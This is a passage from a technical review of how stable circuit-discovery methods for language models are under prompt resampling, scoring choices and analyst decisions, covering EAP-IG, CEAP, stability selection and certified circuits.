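If two circuits have k edges each, and each contains d edges that the other lacks, their Jaccard similarity J is at least 0.8 only when d is at most k/9. Circuits of 100 edges can therefore differ in 11 edges each and still reach 0.8, but circuits of seven edges that differ in just one edge each have a J of 6/8, or 0.75. If every resampled circuit had seven edges, the average J could reach 0.8 only if at least a fifth of the pairs were identical.

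Many of the circuits in the study were about this small. The selection rule starts with the 30 edges that have the highest absolute scores and adds more, up to 2,000, until some path connects the model's input to its output. The final circuit excludes edges that are not on such a path. One near-tie can therefore change several edges at once, because a head's incoming edges are excluded too if its only outgoing edge misses the cutoff. This might explain why the Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small sometimes formed separate clusters. Méloux and colleagues interpret the clusters as a sign that the method alternates between incompatible circuits.

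Some of these small circuits also reproduced the model poorly. For the instruction-trained Llama model on IOI, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings and got circuits of 3 to 12 edges, whose predictions differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. The instability of such circuits is weak evidence about circuits that do explain a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of a model's edges, which would be roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

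Even circuits that usually agree with the full model can be unstable. On Greater-Than, the Llama circuits agreed with the full models on 79% of prompts, but their average Jaccard indices were only 0.42 and 0.33. The circuits for GPT-2 small on IOI agreed with the model on 89% of prompts and had an index of 0.67, so two circuits of 20 edges share about 16. Two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would almost never share even one. EAP-IG therefore finds much the same circuit each time, but about a fifth of its edges change.

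The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is the least informative because the circuit has a single edge, and the index for two single-edge circuits can only be 0 or 1. Excluding this score would lower the average for resampled datasets from 0.56 to 0.50.

### Why new datasets gave more overlap

Surprisingly, circuits overlapped more across new datasets than across resampled versions of one dataset. For the five combinations with all three kinds of data, the average index was 0.43 for resampled data, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so a different mix of tasks doesn't explain the result. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts.

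But new datasets also contain sampling noise. An edge's average score should vary about as much between two new datasets of n prompts as between two bootstrap datasets of n prompts, because the bootstrap is designed to imitate this variation. It does so imperfectly for rankings, but not in a way that would produce such a large gap. If two edges have exactly the same true effect, two new datasets rank them in the same order half the time. Two bootstrap datasets do so about two thirds of the time, because both tend to keep the order found in the original data. For clearly separated edges, bootstrap datasets agree slightly less often than new ones.

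On IOI, the Llama circuits differed from the full model on 66% of prompts when they came from resampled data, but on only 15% when they came from new datasets. Méloux and colleagues see the higher error as evidence that circuits do not generalise well to small changes in the data. But the error was already 65% when they ran the same method on one fixed dataset as part of a comparison of settings. For all eight combinations, the error in that single run was within two percentage points of the average for resampled data. Resampling therefore hardly changed the error, and the new datasets probably differed from the original in some other way.

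One possibility is that the prompts came from different sources. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues used both an existing dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a program from Wang and colleagues that generates new prompts. If they resampled the existing dataset and used the program to create the new ones, the comparison would mix sampling error with differences between the two sources. Differences in dataset size could have a similar effect. A fairer test would generate several datasets of equal size and bootstrap one of them.

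The same uncertainty affects the comparison between models. Méloux and colleagues report that circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and suggest that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. On IOI, the difference was clear with resampled data, where the indices were 0.39 for Llama and 0.67 for GPT-2 small, but only slight with new datasets, where they were 0.86 and 0.88.

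The bootstrap is still a useful diagnostic, and Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error with every circuit. This requires only extra computing time, and a low index is a reason not to attach much meaning to individual edges. Some researchers go further and keep only the edges that appear in the circuits from most resampled datasets. But a high index does not show that the selection is right, because systematic errors, such as those from the faulty ablation code that Huang found, recur on every resampled dataset. The bootstrap also cannot show how the circuit would change under templates, metrics or kinds of patch that the researcher did not use.

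### A score that follows each step

If some of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG estimates effects, a better score might reduce it. Wu and colleagues, who found separate circuits for different sentence templates in GPT-2 small, propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. Let a₀, a₁, …, a_K be the value of one activation along the way, and let g₀, g₁, …, g_(K−1) be the gradient of the task metric with respect to that activation at the start of each step. The two scores are

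EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_(K−1)) / K

CEAP: g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_(K−1)(a_K − a_(K−1)).

EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient across steps, so every gradient has the same weight. CEAP weights each step's gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. The difference matters when an activation changes most where the output barely responds to it.

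Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an output that is the sum of two separate branches. The table divides the change in input into three equal parts.

| Branch | Rise in activation | Gradient | True effect | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of branch A's rise happens in the second part, where it has no effect on the output. EAP-IG nevertheless combines the full rise of 5/3 with an average gradient of 2/3, and ranks A above B. CEAP gives both branches their true effects. (Wu and colleagues print EAP-IG scores three times as large, which does not alter the ranking.)

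They prove that, in this kind of sum, if patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, CEAP gives the first branch the higher absolute score. They call this property additive order preservation. The example shows that EAP-IG lacks it.

The proof applies to branches that contribute independently to a sum. Heads and MLPs add to the residual stream, but later layers transform the total nonlinearly. Wu and colleagues therefore present the property as a minimum requirement for a score. The property also concerns whether the ranking is correct, and a ranking that is correct on each set of prompts could still vary between sets. Whether CEAP makes circuits more stable has to be tested experimentally.

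Wu and colleagues compared the methods on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, treated each template separately, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits at a range of circuit sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's in many cases and about as much in the others.

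This comparison is fairer than one between resampled and new datasets, because both methods used the same prompts and the same target sizes. But four subsamples give only a rough measure of stability, since each circuit appears in three of the six pairs. CEAP's circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour more faithfully than EAP-IG's for nearly all the agreement templates in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive.

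### Different templates, different circuits

A better score cannot remove variation that comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues looked for such variation by using CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. This experiment produced the two groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small that share almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template for the other two tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

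In one pair of agreement prompts, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, but they shared only about 164 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.126. Wu and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other prompt, measuring the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

| | "The senators like to…" | "The teachers the parent" |
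|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the "teachers" prompt worked fairly well on the "senators" prompt, but the reverse was not true. Wu and colleagues conclude that the "senators" circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. The figures don't establish this, because every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A circuit with no effect would therefore probably also give a negative difference. To show a reversal, the result would have to be lower than the difference on the corrupted prompt, and the comparison does not include that difference.

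The grammar of the two prompts may explain some of the difference between their circuits. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so its information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other prompt, the noun is near the beginning, and attention heads have to move its information forward. The two prompts therefore probably don't use exactly the same edges.

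The separation was less sharp for the Greater-Than templates, which differ only in the decade of the starting year. Most of their circuits formed a continuum instead of distinct groups. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges did not meet the faithfulness standard that Wu and colleagues used for the other tasks, so the overlap between these circuits is harder to relate to how the model solves the task.

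Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which are known to have smaller circuits, would use one circuit for many templates. When the task was to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. When the task was to distinguish "else" from "elif", the index was 0.39 in both. All these figures are far above the 0.03 expected from random circuits of the same size, but there is no sign that sparsity merges the circuits. Overlap between templates did rise as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did overlap between the circuits for the two tasks.

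In their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Wu and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because a task can appear in countless templates. In the full paper, they say only that this may be unattainable. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Unlimited templates do not require unlimited circuits, and their 30 agreement templates produced only two main groups in GPT-2 small. A researcher might cover most of a task with a few circuits, but would need to predict which one a new template will use. Wu and colleagues note that nobody yet has a principled way to do this.

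A circuit that is stable under the bootstrap may therefore be an average of several different circuits. If half the prompts in a dataset use one circuit and half use another, resampling will barely change the proportions. Much the same mixture of edges will have the highest average scores each time, so the Jaccard index may be high even though no single prompt uses all the selected edges. Finding circuits separately for each template before averaging would expose the mixture.

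### Extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can seem to fail badly on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that most of these extreme scores result from how researchers calculate faithfulness. Let Q be the change in the task metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and let Q′ be the change when only the circuit can respond. Faithfulness is Q′/Q, and unfaithfulness is its distance from 1:

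U = |1 − Q′/Q|.

If the full model's change, Q, is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, U is 0.1. If the changes are 0.01 and −0.04, the circuit's error is still 0.05, but U is 5. A small error can therefore produce a large U when Q is very small.

Wu and colleagues found a circuit of roughly 800 edges in GPT-2 small from a single agreement prompt, yet U for that same prompt was about 20. U was only 0.267 with 31 edges, and it reached about 80 at some larger sizes. Across prompts from the same template, high values of U tended to occur where Q was close to zero. The absolute difference between Q′ and Q tended to be smaller for those prompts.

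The small denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues show that when the model responds weakly to a prompt, the scores are spread more evenly over its edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of their total. The circuit therefore leaves out relatively more of the computation on such prompts, even if the absolute error is small.

Wu and colleagues recommend adding up Q′ and Q over all prompts before dividing, so that a few weak prompts don't dominate the result. In the two-prompt example, the average of the separate U values is 2.55, while the totals, 0.41 for the circuit and 0.51 for the full model, give an unfaithfulness of 0.20. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel in the totals. If the circuit's change on the second prompt had been 0.06 instead of −0.04, both totals would have been 0.51 and the circuit would have seemed perfect, despite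 being wrong by 0.05 on each prompt. Reporting the average absolute difference between Q′ and Q alongside the ratio would reveal such errors.

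## The case for keeping only components that survive resampling

When resampling changes a circuit, a researcher can report the variation, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, or drop the components that are not selected consistently. To drop them, the researcher runs the discovery method on many random subsets of the prompts and keeps only the components it selects nearly every time.

Even three runs help filter out edges selected by chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran ACDC three times on prompts of the same kind and found that 27% to 79% of edges appeared in only one or two of the three circuits. It recommends keeping the edges that appear in at least two. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges had any effect, and each run used new prompts and selected 200 edges by chance, an edge would have a 0.6% chance of selection in each run and about a 1 in 9,000 chance of selection in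 at least two. About four edges would then be kept, compared with 200 from a single run.

With more runs, a researcher can also get a mathematical guarantee, although some of these are about how the selection method behaves rather than about the model.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Stability Selection*. They designed it for problems such as finding the few genes among thousands that affect a trait, but it can be used with any selection method.

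1. Draw a random half of the data, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half.
3. Repeat the first two steps about 100 times.
4. Keep the components that appear in at least a share π of the runs.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a π between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that the choice makes little difference. If the method selects q of the p components in an average run, the expected number of false selections, E(V), has an upper limit:

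E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

Suppose a researcher selects 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges in each run and keeps those that appear in at least 90% of runs. The expected number of false edges is then at most 200² / (0.8 × 32,491), or about 1.5. This bound grows with the square of the number of edges selected per run, so selecting 1,000 would raise it to 38. To keep the chance of any false edge below 5%, the researcher could select only 36 edges per run.

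The formula comes from comparing two halves of the data that share no prompts. If an edge with no effect has probability q/p of being selected in one half, it has probability (q/p)² of being selected in both. An edge that appears in 90% of all runs must appear in both halves of at least 80% of such pairs, because each run it misses rules out only one pair. An edge with no effect appears in both halves of a fraction (q/p)² of pairs on average, so the probability that this fraction reaches 80% is at most (q/p)²/0.8. Multiplying by the number of edges, p, gives the bound.

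### Whether the bound holds for edges

This argument holds only if every component with no effect has the same chance of selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume a slightly stronger condition called exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels of components with no effect would not change the probability of any selection. They concede that this is "perhaps stronger than one would wish". They also assume that the data points are independent and that the method does no worse than random guessing.

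The assumption can hold even when edges are correlated, if all the edges with no effect are equally correlated. But edges in a transformer are unlikely to be so uniform. Edges that leave the same head probably have more closely related scores than edges in distant layers, and some scores vary much more across prompts than others.

The bound can be badly wrong when some edges' scores vary much more than others'. Suppose no edge has any effect, but the scores of 400 edges vary ten times as much as those of the rest. The top 200 will nearly always come from these 400, so each of them has about a 50% chance of selection instead of 0.6%. All the halves come from the same prompts, so an edge that scores high by chance on the full set will also score high on most of them. If the errors are normal and independent, about ten of the 400 edges will appear in at least 90% of runs, although the bound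 is 1.5.

A researcher could check for this problem by reversing the signs of patching effects at random, as Wessel did, and running the whole procedure on the result. Meinshausen and Bühlmann did a similar test with data on 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, which removed any link between the shuffled genes and the production of a vitamin, the outcome being predicted. An ordinary regression tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one, and a version that also randomised the regression's penalties ranked all six above them. The bound also held up well in their other numerical examples, but none of this evidence concerns circuit edges.

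Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the need for exchangeability by drawing the subsets in pairs that share no data. Their bound is also 1.5 for the 200-edge example, but it counts edges with a below-average chance of selection, not edges with no effect. In the example with 400 highly variable edges, each has a 50% chance of selection, so none counts towards the bound, and the bound holds even though about ten edges with no effect pass. Shah and Samworth argue that a procedure built on a selection method can only be expected to keep what that method tends to select.

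*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the same voting idea to circuits by varying the pruning thresholds instead of the prompts. Parekh claims no formal error guarantee, because a fixed list of thresholds does not meet the exchangeability assumption.

Correlation can also make stability selection miss components that matter. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes "vote splitting", in which two nearly identical features are each selected in only some of the runs, so neither reaches the cutoff. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows that this happens with the lasso, a regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to pick only one of a group of similar features. EAP scores each edge separately, so it would give two identical edges the same score and usually select both or neither. Vote splitting is more likely with ACDC, which may delete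 either of two edges that can replace each other.

Resampling also cannot remove an error that recurs in every subset. *Causal Stability Selection* (Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, 2026) reports a simulation in which 10 of 100 correlated traits determined how much a patient benefited from a treatment. When the selection methods used each patient's true benefit, a form of stability selection found all ten traits on average, with very few false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure exceeded its target false discovery rate, largely because the traits were correlated. When the methods used estimates of the benefit instead, all of them, including stability selection, exceeded their targets.

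Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi greatly reduced false selections by re-estimating the benefit for each subset. With EAP, a researcher would also need to measure the true patching effects of the edges that survive resampling, because EAP's linear approximation can be wrong in the same direction on every set of prompts.

### Filtering edges by the sign of their scores

Researchers competed to find better circuits in a shared task based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of models and tasks. In one entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap to remove edges with inconsistent EAP-IG scores. Across ten samples of prompts, scores changed sign for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

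Their filter scores every edge on ten bootstrap datasets and calculates the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of its ten scores. It keeps the edge if the interval

μ ± 1.96 × σ/√10

lies entirely above or entirely below a fixed threshold.

This interval is too narrow to measure sampling error. The standard deviation across bootstrap datasets, σ, already estimates the score's standard error. Dividing it by √10 gives the error in the average of the ten bootstrap scores, which a researcher could shrink indefinitely by running more bootstraps, without collecting new prompts. For an edge with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the filter's interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17, so the edge would pass a threshold of zero. An interval based on the full standard deviation would run from −0.14 to 0.34. About two of the edge's ten scores would be negative, and the filter should remove edges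 with such inconsistent scores.

The benchmark evaluates circuits of many sizes with two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components that make the right answer less likely can outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the curve is from perfect faithfulness, and lower is better. The table compares circuits built the standard way, with and without filtering, on the validation data.

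| Task and model | CPR, standard | CPR, filtered | CMD, standard | CMD, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

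Filtering raised the CPR in all six cases but made the CMD worse in four, sometimes by a lot. The filtered circuits were better at producing right answers but often worse at matching the model's behavior. Nikankin and colleagues used the filter only when aiming for a high CPR. On the public test data, they combined it with a more exact way of assembling the circuit, and the CPR rose in four cases and fell in two.

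The organisers' private test gave similar results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 1.89 for the team's combined method on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for ordinary EAP-IG. The combined method scored higher in seven of nine cases, but it included other changes to edge selection, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing edges with strong but inconsistent effects may make a circuit behave more like the full model. The validation results for CMD give only mixed support for this.

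### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits* (ICML 2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues go further and try to prove that small changes to a dataset cannot change the circuit. Their method works with any discovery algorithm.

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat the first two steps 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
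4. Label a component "in" if its probability of selection is above a threshold τ, and "out" if its probability of being left out is above τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the "in" components. Because 1,000 runs give only an estimate of each probability, the method applies a statistical test before it assigns a label. It uses a separate first batch of runs to decide whether to test a component for "in" or "out", so the same data isn't used both to choose the hypothesis and to test it.

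The main theorem states a confidence level of 99.9% without specifying whether it applies to each component or to all of them jointly. The proof in the appendix covers one component at a time, but the algorithm applies a Bonferroni correction for the total number of components, so the confidence is joint. With τ = 0.95 and 32,491 edges, an edge needs about 984 of the 1,000 votes to count as "in".

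The certified radius is the number of edits to the dataset that the guarantee covers, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = floor(log(1.5 − τ) / log p).

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the ratio is 0.598/0.511, or 1.17, so the radius is 1.

If r examples change, a random subset leaves out all of them, and is therefore unaffected, with probability pʳ. The changes can therefore lower a component's probability of selection by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ will keep a majority of the votes if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

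The proof shows only that a component keeps its majority within the radius, so an "in" component cannot become an "out" component, or the reverse. In their theorem, Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the label itself cannot change. But with τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, one edit could reduce a component's probability of selection from just over 0.95 to just over 0.55. The component would still have a majority, but a second run of the full method would abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

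### What a radius of 59 requires

At a deletion rate of 0.6, the radius cannot exceed 1, however high τ is. A larger radius requires deleting more of the data in each run. The table shows the effect for a dataset of 100 prompts when τ is 0.95.

| Deletion rate | Radius | Average number of prompts left | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 40 | Almost zero |
| 0.85 | 3 | 15 | Almost zero |
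| 0.95 | 11 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 59 | 1 | 37% |

Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts for each of their language tasks and reported radii of up to 59, so more than a third of the subsets in those runs should have been empty. If an empty subset produced an empty circuit, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, so none would pass. The published circuits are not empty, so the software presumably handles these subsets differently.

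If the method redraws empty subsets until at least one prompt is left, the proof no longer applies. After edits to 59 of the 100 prompts, a non-empty subset would contain no edited prompts only 29% of the time, and the proof needs 55%. A radius of 59 is also implausible, since it would mean that a circuit kept its components after someone replaced 59 of its 100 prompts with text from another task. The same problem affects the reported radii of 42 and 50, which were also computed with a deletion rate of 0.99, but it hardly affects the radius of 9 for ordinary IOI prompts, which was computed with a rate of 0.95.

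Large radii are more credible with more data. In tests on images, circuits with a radius of 59 did poorly when each class had 50 images. With 1,000 images per class, a deletion rate of 0.99 leaves about ten images in each subset. In that setting, the certified circuits outperformed ordinary ones on all five image datasets.

### Results on GPT-2 small and ImageNet

Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small. They measured how often each circuit alone gave the right answer on held-out prompts of the original kind and on prompts with distracting text added. The table shows each method's highest accuracy at any circuit size and the share of edges in the circuit that achieved it.

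| Task | Edges, ordinary | Edges, certified | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI, harder version | 20% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI with distractors | 80% | 48.7% | 99% | 100% |
| IOI, harder version, with distractors | 30% | 29.7% | 85% | 91% |
| Greater-Than with distractors | 4% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |

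The certified circuits were smaller in every case, usually by a wide margin. The comparison favours them somewhat, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of deletion rate and threshold for each row and reported the one with the highest accuracy. The improvement from 85% to 91% is only six of 100 test prompts, so this choice could explain part of it. The reductions in size are harder to explain this way. They show that the model can get the right answer without the discarded edges, though it may still use those edges when they are present.

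The image tests used ResNet-101, a network that classifies photographs, and 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For each class, Anani and colleagues found a circuit from 50 images and measured how often it recognised that class. Ordinary circuits reached 83% accuracy with 70% of the network's channels (its equivalent of neurons), while certified circuits reached 95% with 34%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, ordinary circuits reached 60% accuracy and certified circuits reached 94%.

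These accuracies far exceed the full network's 78% on the ordinary images and 7% on ImageNet-A, but they don't show that the circuits recognise objects better. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The ordinary ImageNet test also reused the images from which the circuits were derived. Testing each circuit on other classes would show whether certification improves recognition or just makes the circuit more likely to output its own class.

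Anani and colleagues also tested a less strict threshold on the same 1,000 subsets, keeping every channel that appeared in more than half of the circuits. This majority vote did better than an ordinary circuit and worse than a certified one on all five image datasets, so averaging alone does not explain the certified circuits' gains on this measure. They also repeated the full method 40 times with different random deletions, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.97. This high index shows that 1,000 subsets are enough for a stable result, but every repetition started from the same images, so it does not show that new images would give the same circuit.

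Resampling 1,000 times can be fast. Running the algorithm from scratch on each subset took 1,007 seconds per image class, but saving each image's scores and averaging them for each subset reduced this to 2.4 seconds. Finding a single ordinary circuit took about one second. The same shortcut works for EAP-IG, whose scores are averages over prompts, but not for ACDC, which has to measure new effects after each deletion. In a test of *CircuitKIT*, one ACDC run on IOI in GPT-2 small took 55 minutes, including evaluation, so 1,000 runs at that speed would take 38 days.

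### Stable selections that mislead

A component can survive every resampling and still not do what the researcher thinks it does. For example, a head that always attended four tokens back would help on all of Huang's copying prompts, so it would appear in the circuit from every subset, and certification would label it "in". With a radius of 9, it would remain in a majority of those circuits even if the researcher added nine prompts that exposed the mistake.

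High deletion rates can also remove components that matter. If half the prompts use one circuit and half use another, as Wu and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement, an edge that belongs to only one circuit will get about half the votes when most subsets contain a single prompt, so the method will abstain on it. Since the two groups of agreement circuits share almost no edges, the certified circuit could be nearly empty even though each group has a clear circuit. With a lower deletion rate, most subsets would contain both kinds of prompt, and the method could produce a mixture of the two circuits, as the bootstrap can. Resampling whole templates instead of individual prompts would help reveal both problems.

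Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of selected edges that have no average effect on prompts of the kind tested. Certification sets no such limit, because its guarantee does not concern an edge's true effect. If the scoring method consistently overrates 100 edges with no effect, certification can still label all 100 "in". However, controlling the false discovery rate would not remove the head that attends four tokens back, because that head does have an effect on the prompts.

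Stability selection comes closer to controlling false discoveries, but it limits their expected number, which can be greater than one, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains. An expected 1.5 false edges would matter little in a list of 100 edges but could be half of a list of three.

A list with no false discoveries can also be unstable. Suppose 1,000 edges have small but real effects and a study has a 50% chance of detecting each one. Two studies would each find about 500 of these edges, but only about 250 would appear on both lists, for a Jaccard index of one third. A researcher who kept only the edges that appeared in at least 90% of such studies would discard nearly all of these real edges.

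## The case that analysts' choices matter more than sampling error

Resampling the prompts shows how much a circuit would change if a researcher repeated the same analysis on similar data. Another researcher might reasonably choose a different metric, kind of ablation or cutoff and find a different circuit. Adding prompts doesn't remove this disagreement. If the disagreement is larger than sampling error, corrections and bootstraps account for only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

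### New prompts compared with new settings

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* directly compares the effects of sampling error and analysts' choices. It ranks the attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, by several scores meant to find heads that handle visual information. The top-100 lists from two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 heads. With the same number of examples, changing the collection of images left a median of 84 heads in common, and changing the question type left 55. Changing the text position from which the score reads a head's attention left 49.

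Some of these changes alter what the score measures. A head that attends to the image while the model processes the question may do a different job from one that attends to it just before the answer, so the two lists may not estimate the same thing. Readers can't tell which kind of head was selected when a paper simply lists a model's "visual heads".

The evidence from Méloux and colleagues is less one-sided. They kept the data fixed and ran seven versions of the EAP method on the instruction-trained Llama model, which differed in how they estimated gradients, how they combined scores across prompts and what they substituted for the original activations. They compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest Jaccard index on IOI was 0.071, from circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge. On Greater-Than it was 0.086, from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared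 three.

On average, though, changing the method and resampling the prompts had effects of roughly the same size for these very small circuits. The other six circuits had an average index of 0.31 on Greater-Than, 0.31 on IOI and 0.71 on subject–verb agreement, while resampling the prompts gave 0.33, 0.34 and 0.69. The two sets are not strictly comparable. The first measures similarity to a typical circuit and the second averages over all pairs, so two arbitrary versions of the method probably overlap less than the first set suggests.

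Which matters more therefore depends partly on the number of prompts, since only sampling error shrinks as a study grows.

### Mahale's 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested many choices together to see whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation. The motivation was legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of how those systems work, and a circuit might seem suitable evidence.

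The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied seven choices:

- the quantity that the discovery method tries to explain (seven options)
- the kind of ablation (seven)
- the type of corrupted prompt, for the five kinds of ablation that use one (four)
- the metric for evaluating circuits (four)
- the threshold (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed that selects the sample of prompts (five)

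Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. One of the seven discovery options crashed because of a software library error, leaving 15,840 combinations of options, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit of 10 to 10,000 edges.

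A fixed program turned each circuit into a simple claim about where the behaviour takes place and how many components it involves. The main version had three options for location (early, middle or late layers) and three for size (sparse, moderate or distributed), giving nine possible claims.

The flip rate, F, is the probability that two different specifications give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

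where n_c is the number of specifications that give claim c and N is the total number. Suppose six of ten analysts name the early layers and four name the late ones. Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 15 agree on the early layers and 6 on the late ones, so F is 24/45, or 0.53. With nine claims, F can reach about 0.89, when all of them are equally common.

Mahale found that the claims differed in 73.2% of pairs (F = 0.732). The most common claim, a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications. The next most common, a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. The circuits themselves also had little in common. Their median Jaccard index was 0.04, which Mahale describes as sharing 4% of their edges.

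### What standardising one choice achieves

If most of the disagreement came from one choice, researchers could agree on a standard for it. Mahale tested whether one choice was responsible by calculating the flip rate only among specifications that shared a choice.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Kind of ablation | 0.701 | 0.030 |
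| Discovery objective | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corrupted prompts | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt wording | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Prompt sample | 0.731 | 0.001 |

The last row is weaker evidence that analysts' choices matter more than the contrast between the metric and the prompt sample suggests. Suppose sampling noise decided every claim, like a separate coin toss for each specification. F would be 0.5, and fixing the seed would leave it at 0.5, because the remaining specifications would still have different tosses. The reduction of 0.001 shows that no sample pushes the claims consistently in one direction. Measuring how much the sample matters would require comparing specifications that differ only in the sample.

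The other rows have the same problem when two choices interact. Mahale found that the combination of ablation and corrupted prompt explained 78.8% of the variation in log circuit size, and size has a large effect on the claim. Fixing both choices might therefore reduce the flip rate by much more than the two small reductions in the table suggest.

The figure for the metric also depends on which specifications produced a circuit. Only 0.3% failed to produce one with comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the circuit is removed. The failure rate was 63.0% for KL divergence, 67.9% for logit difference and 77.9% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the results instead of the intended quarter. It also supplies about 77% of the pairs that share a metric, so the remaining flip rate of 0.594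 mostly reflects pairs of analysts who both use comprehensiveness. The rate could be higher or lower if analysts all used logit difference, the usual metric for IOI.

### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

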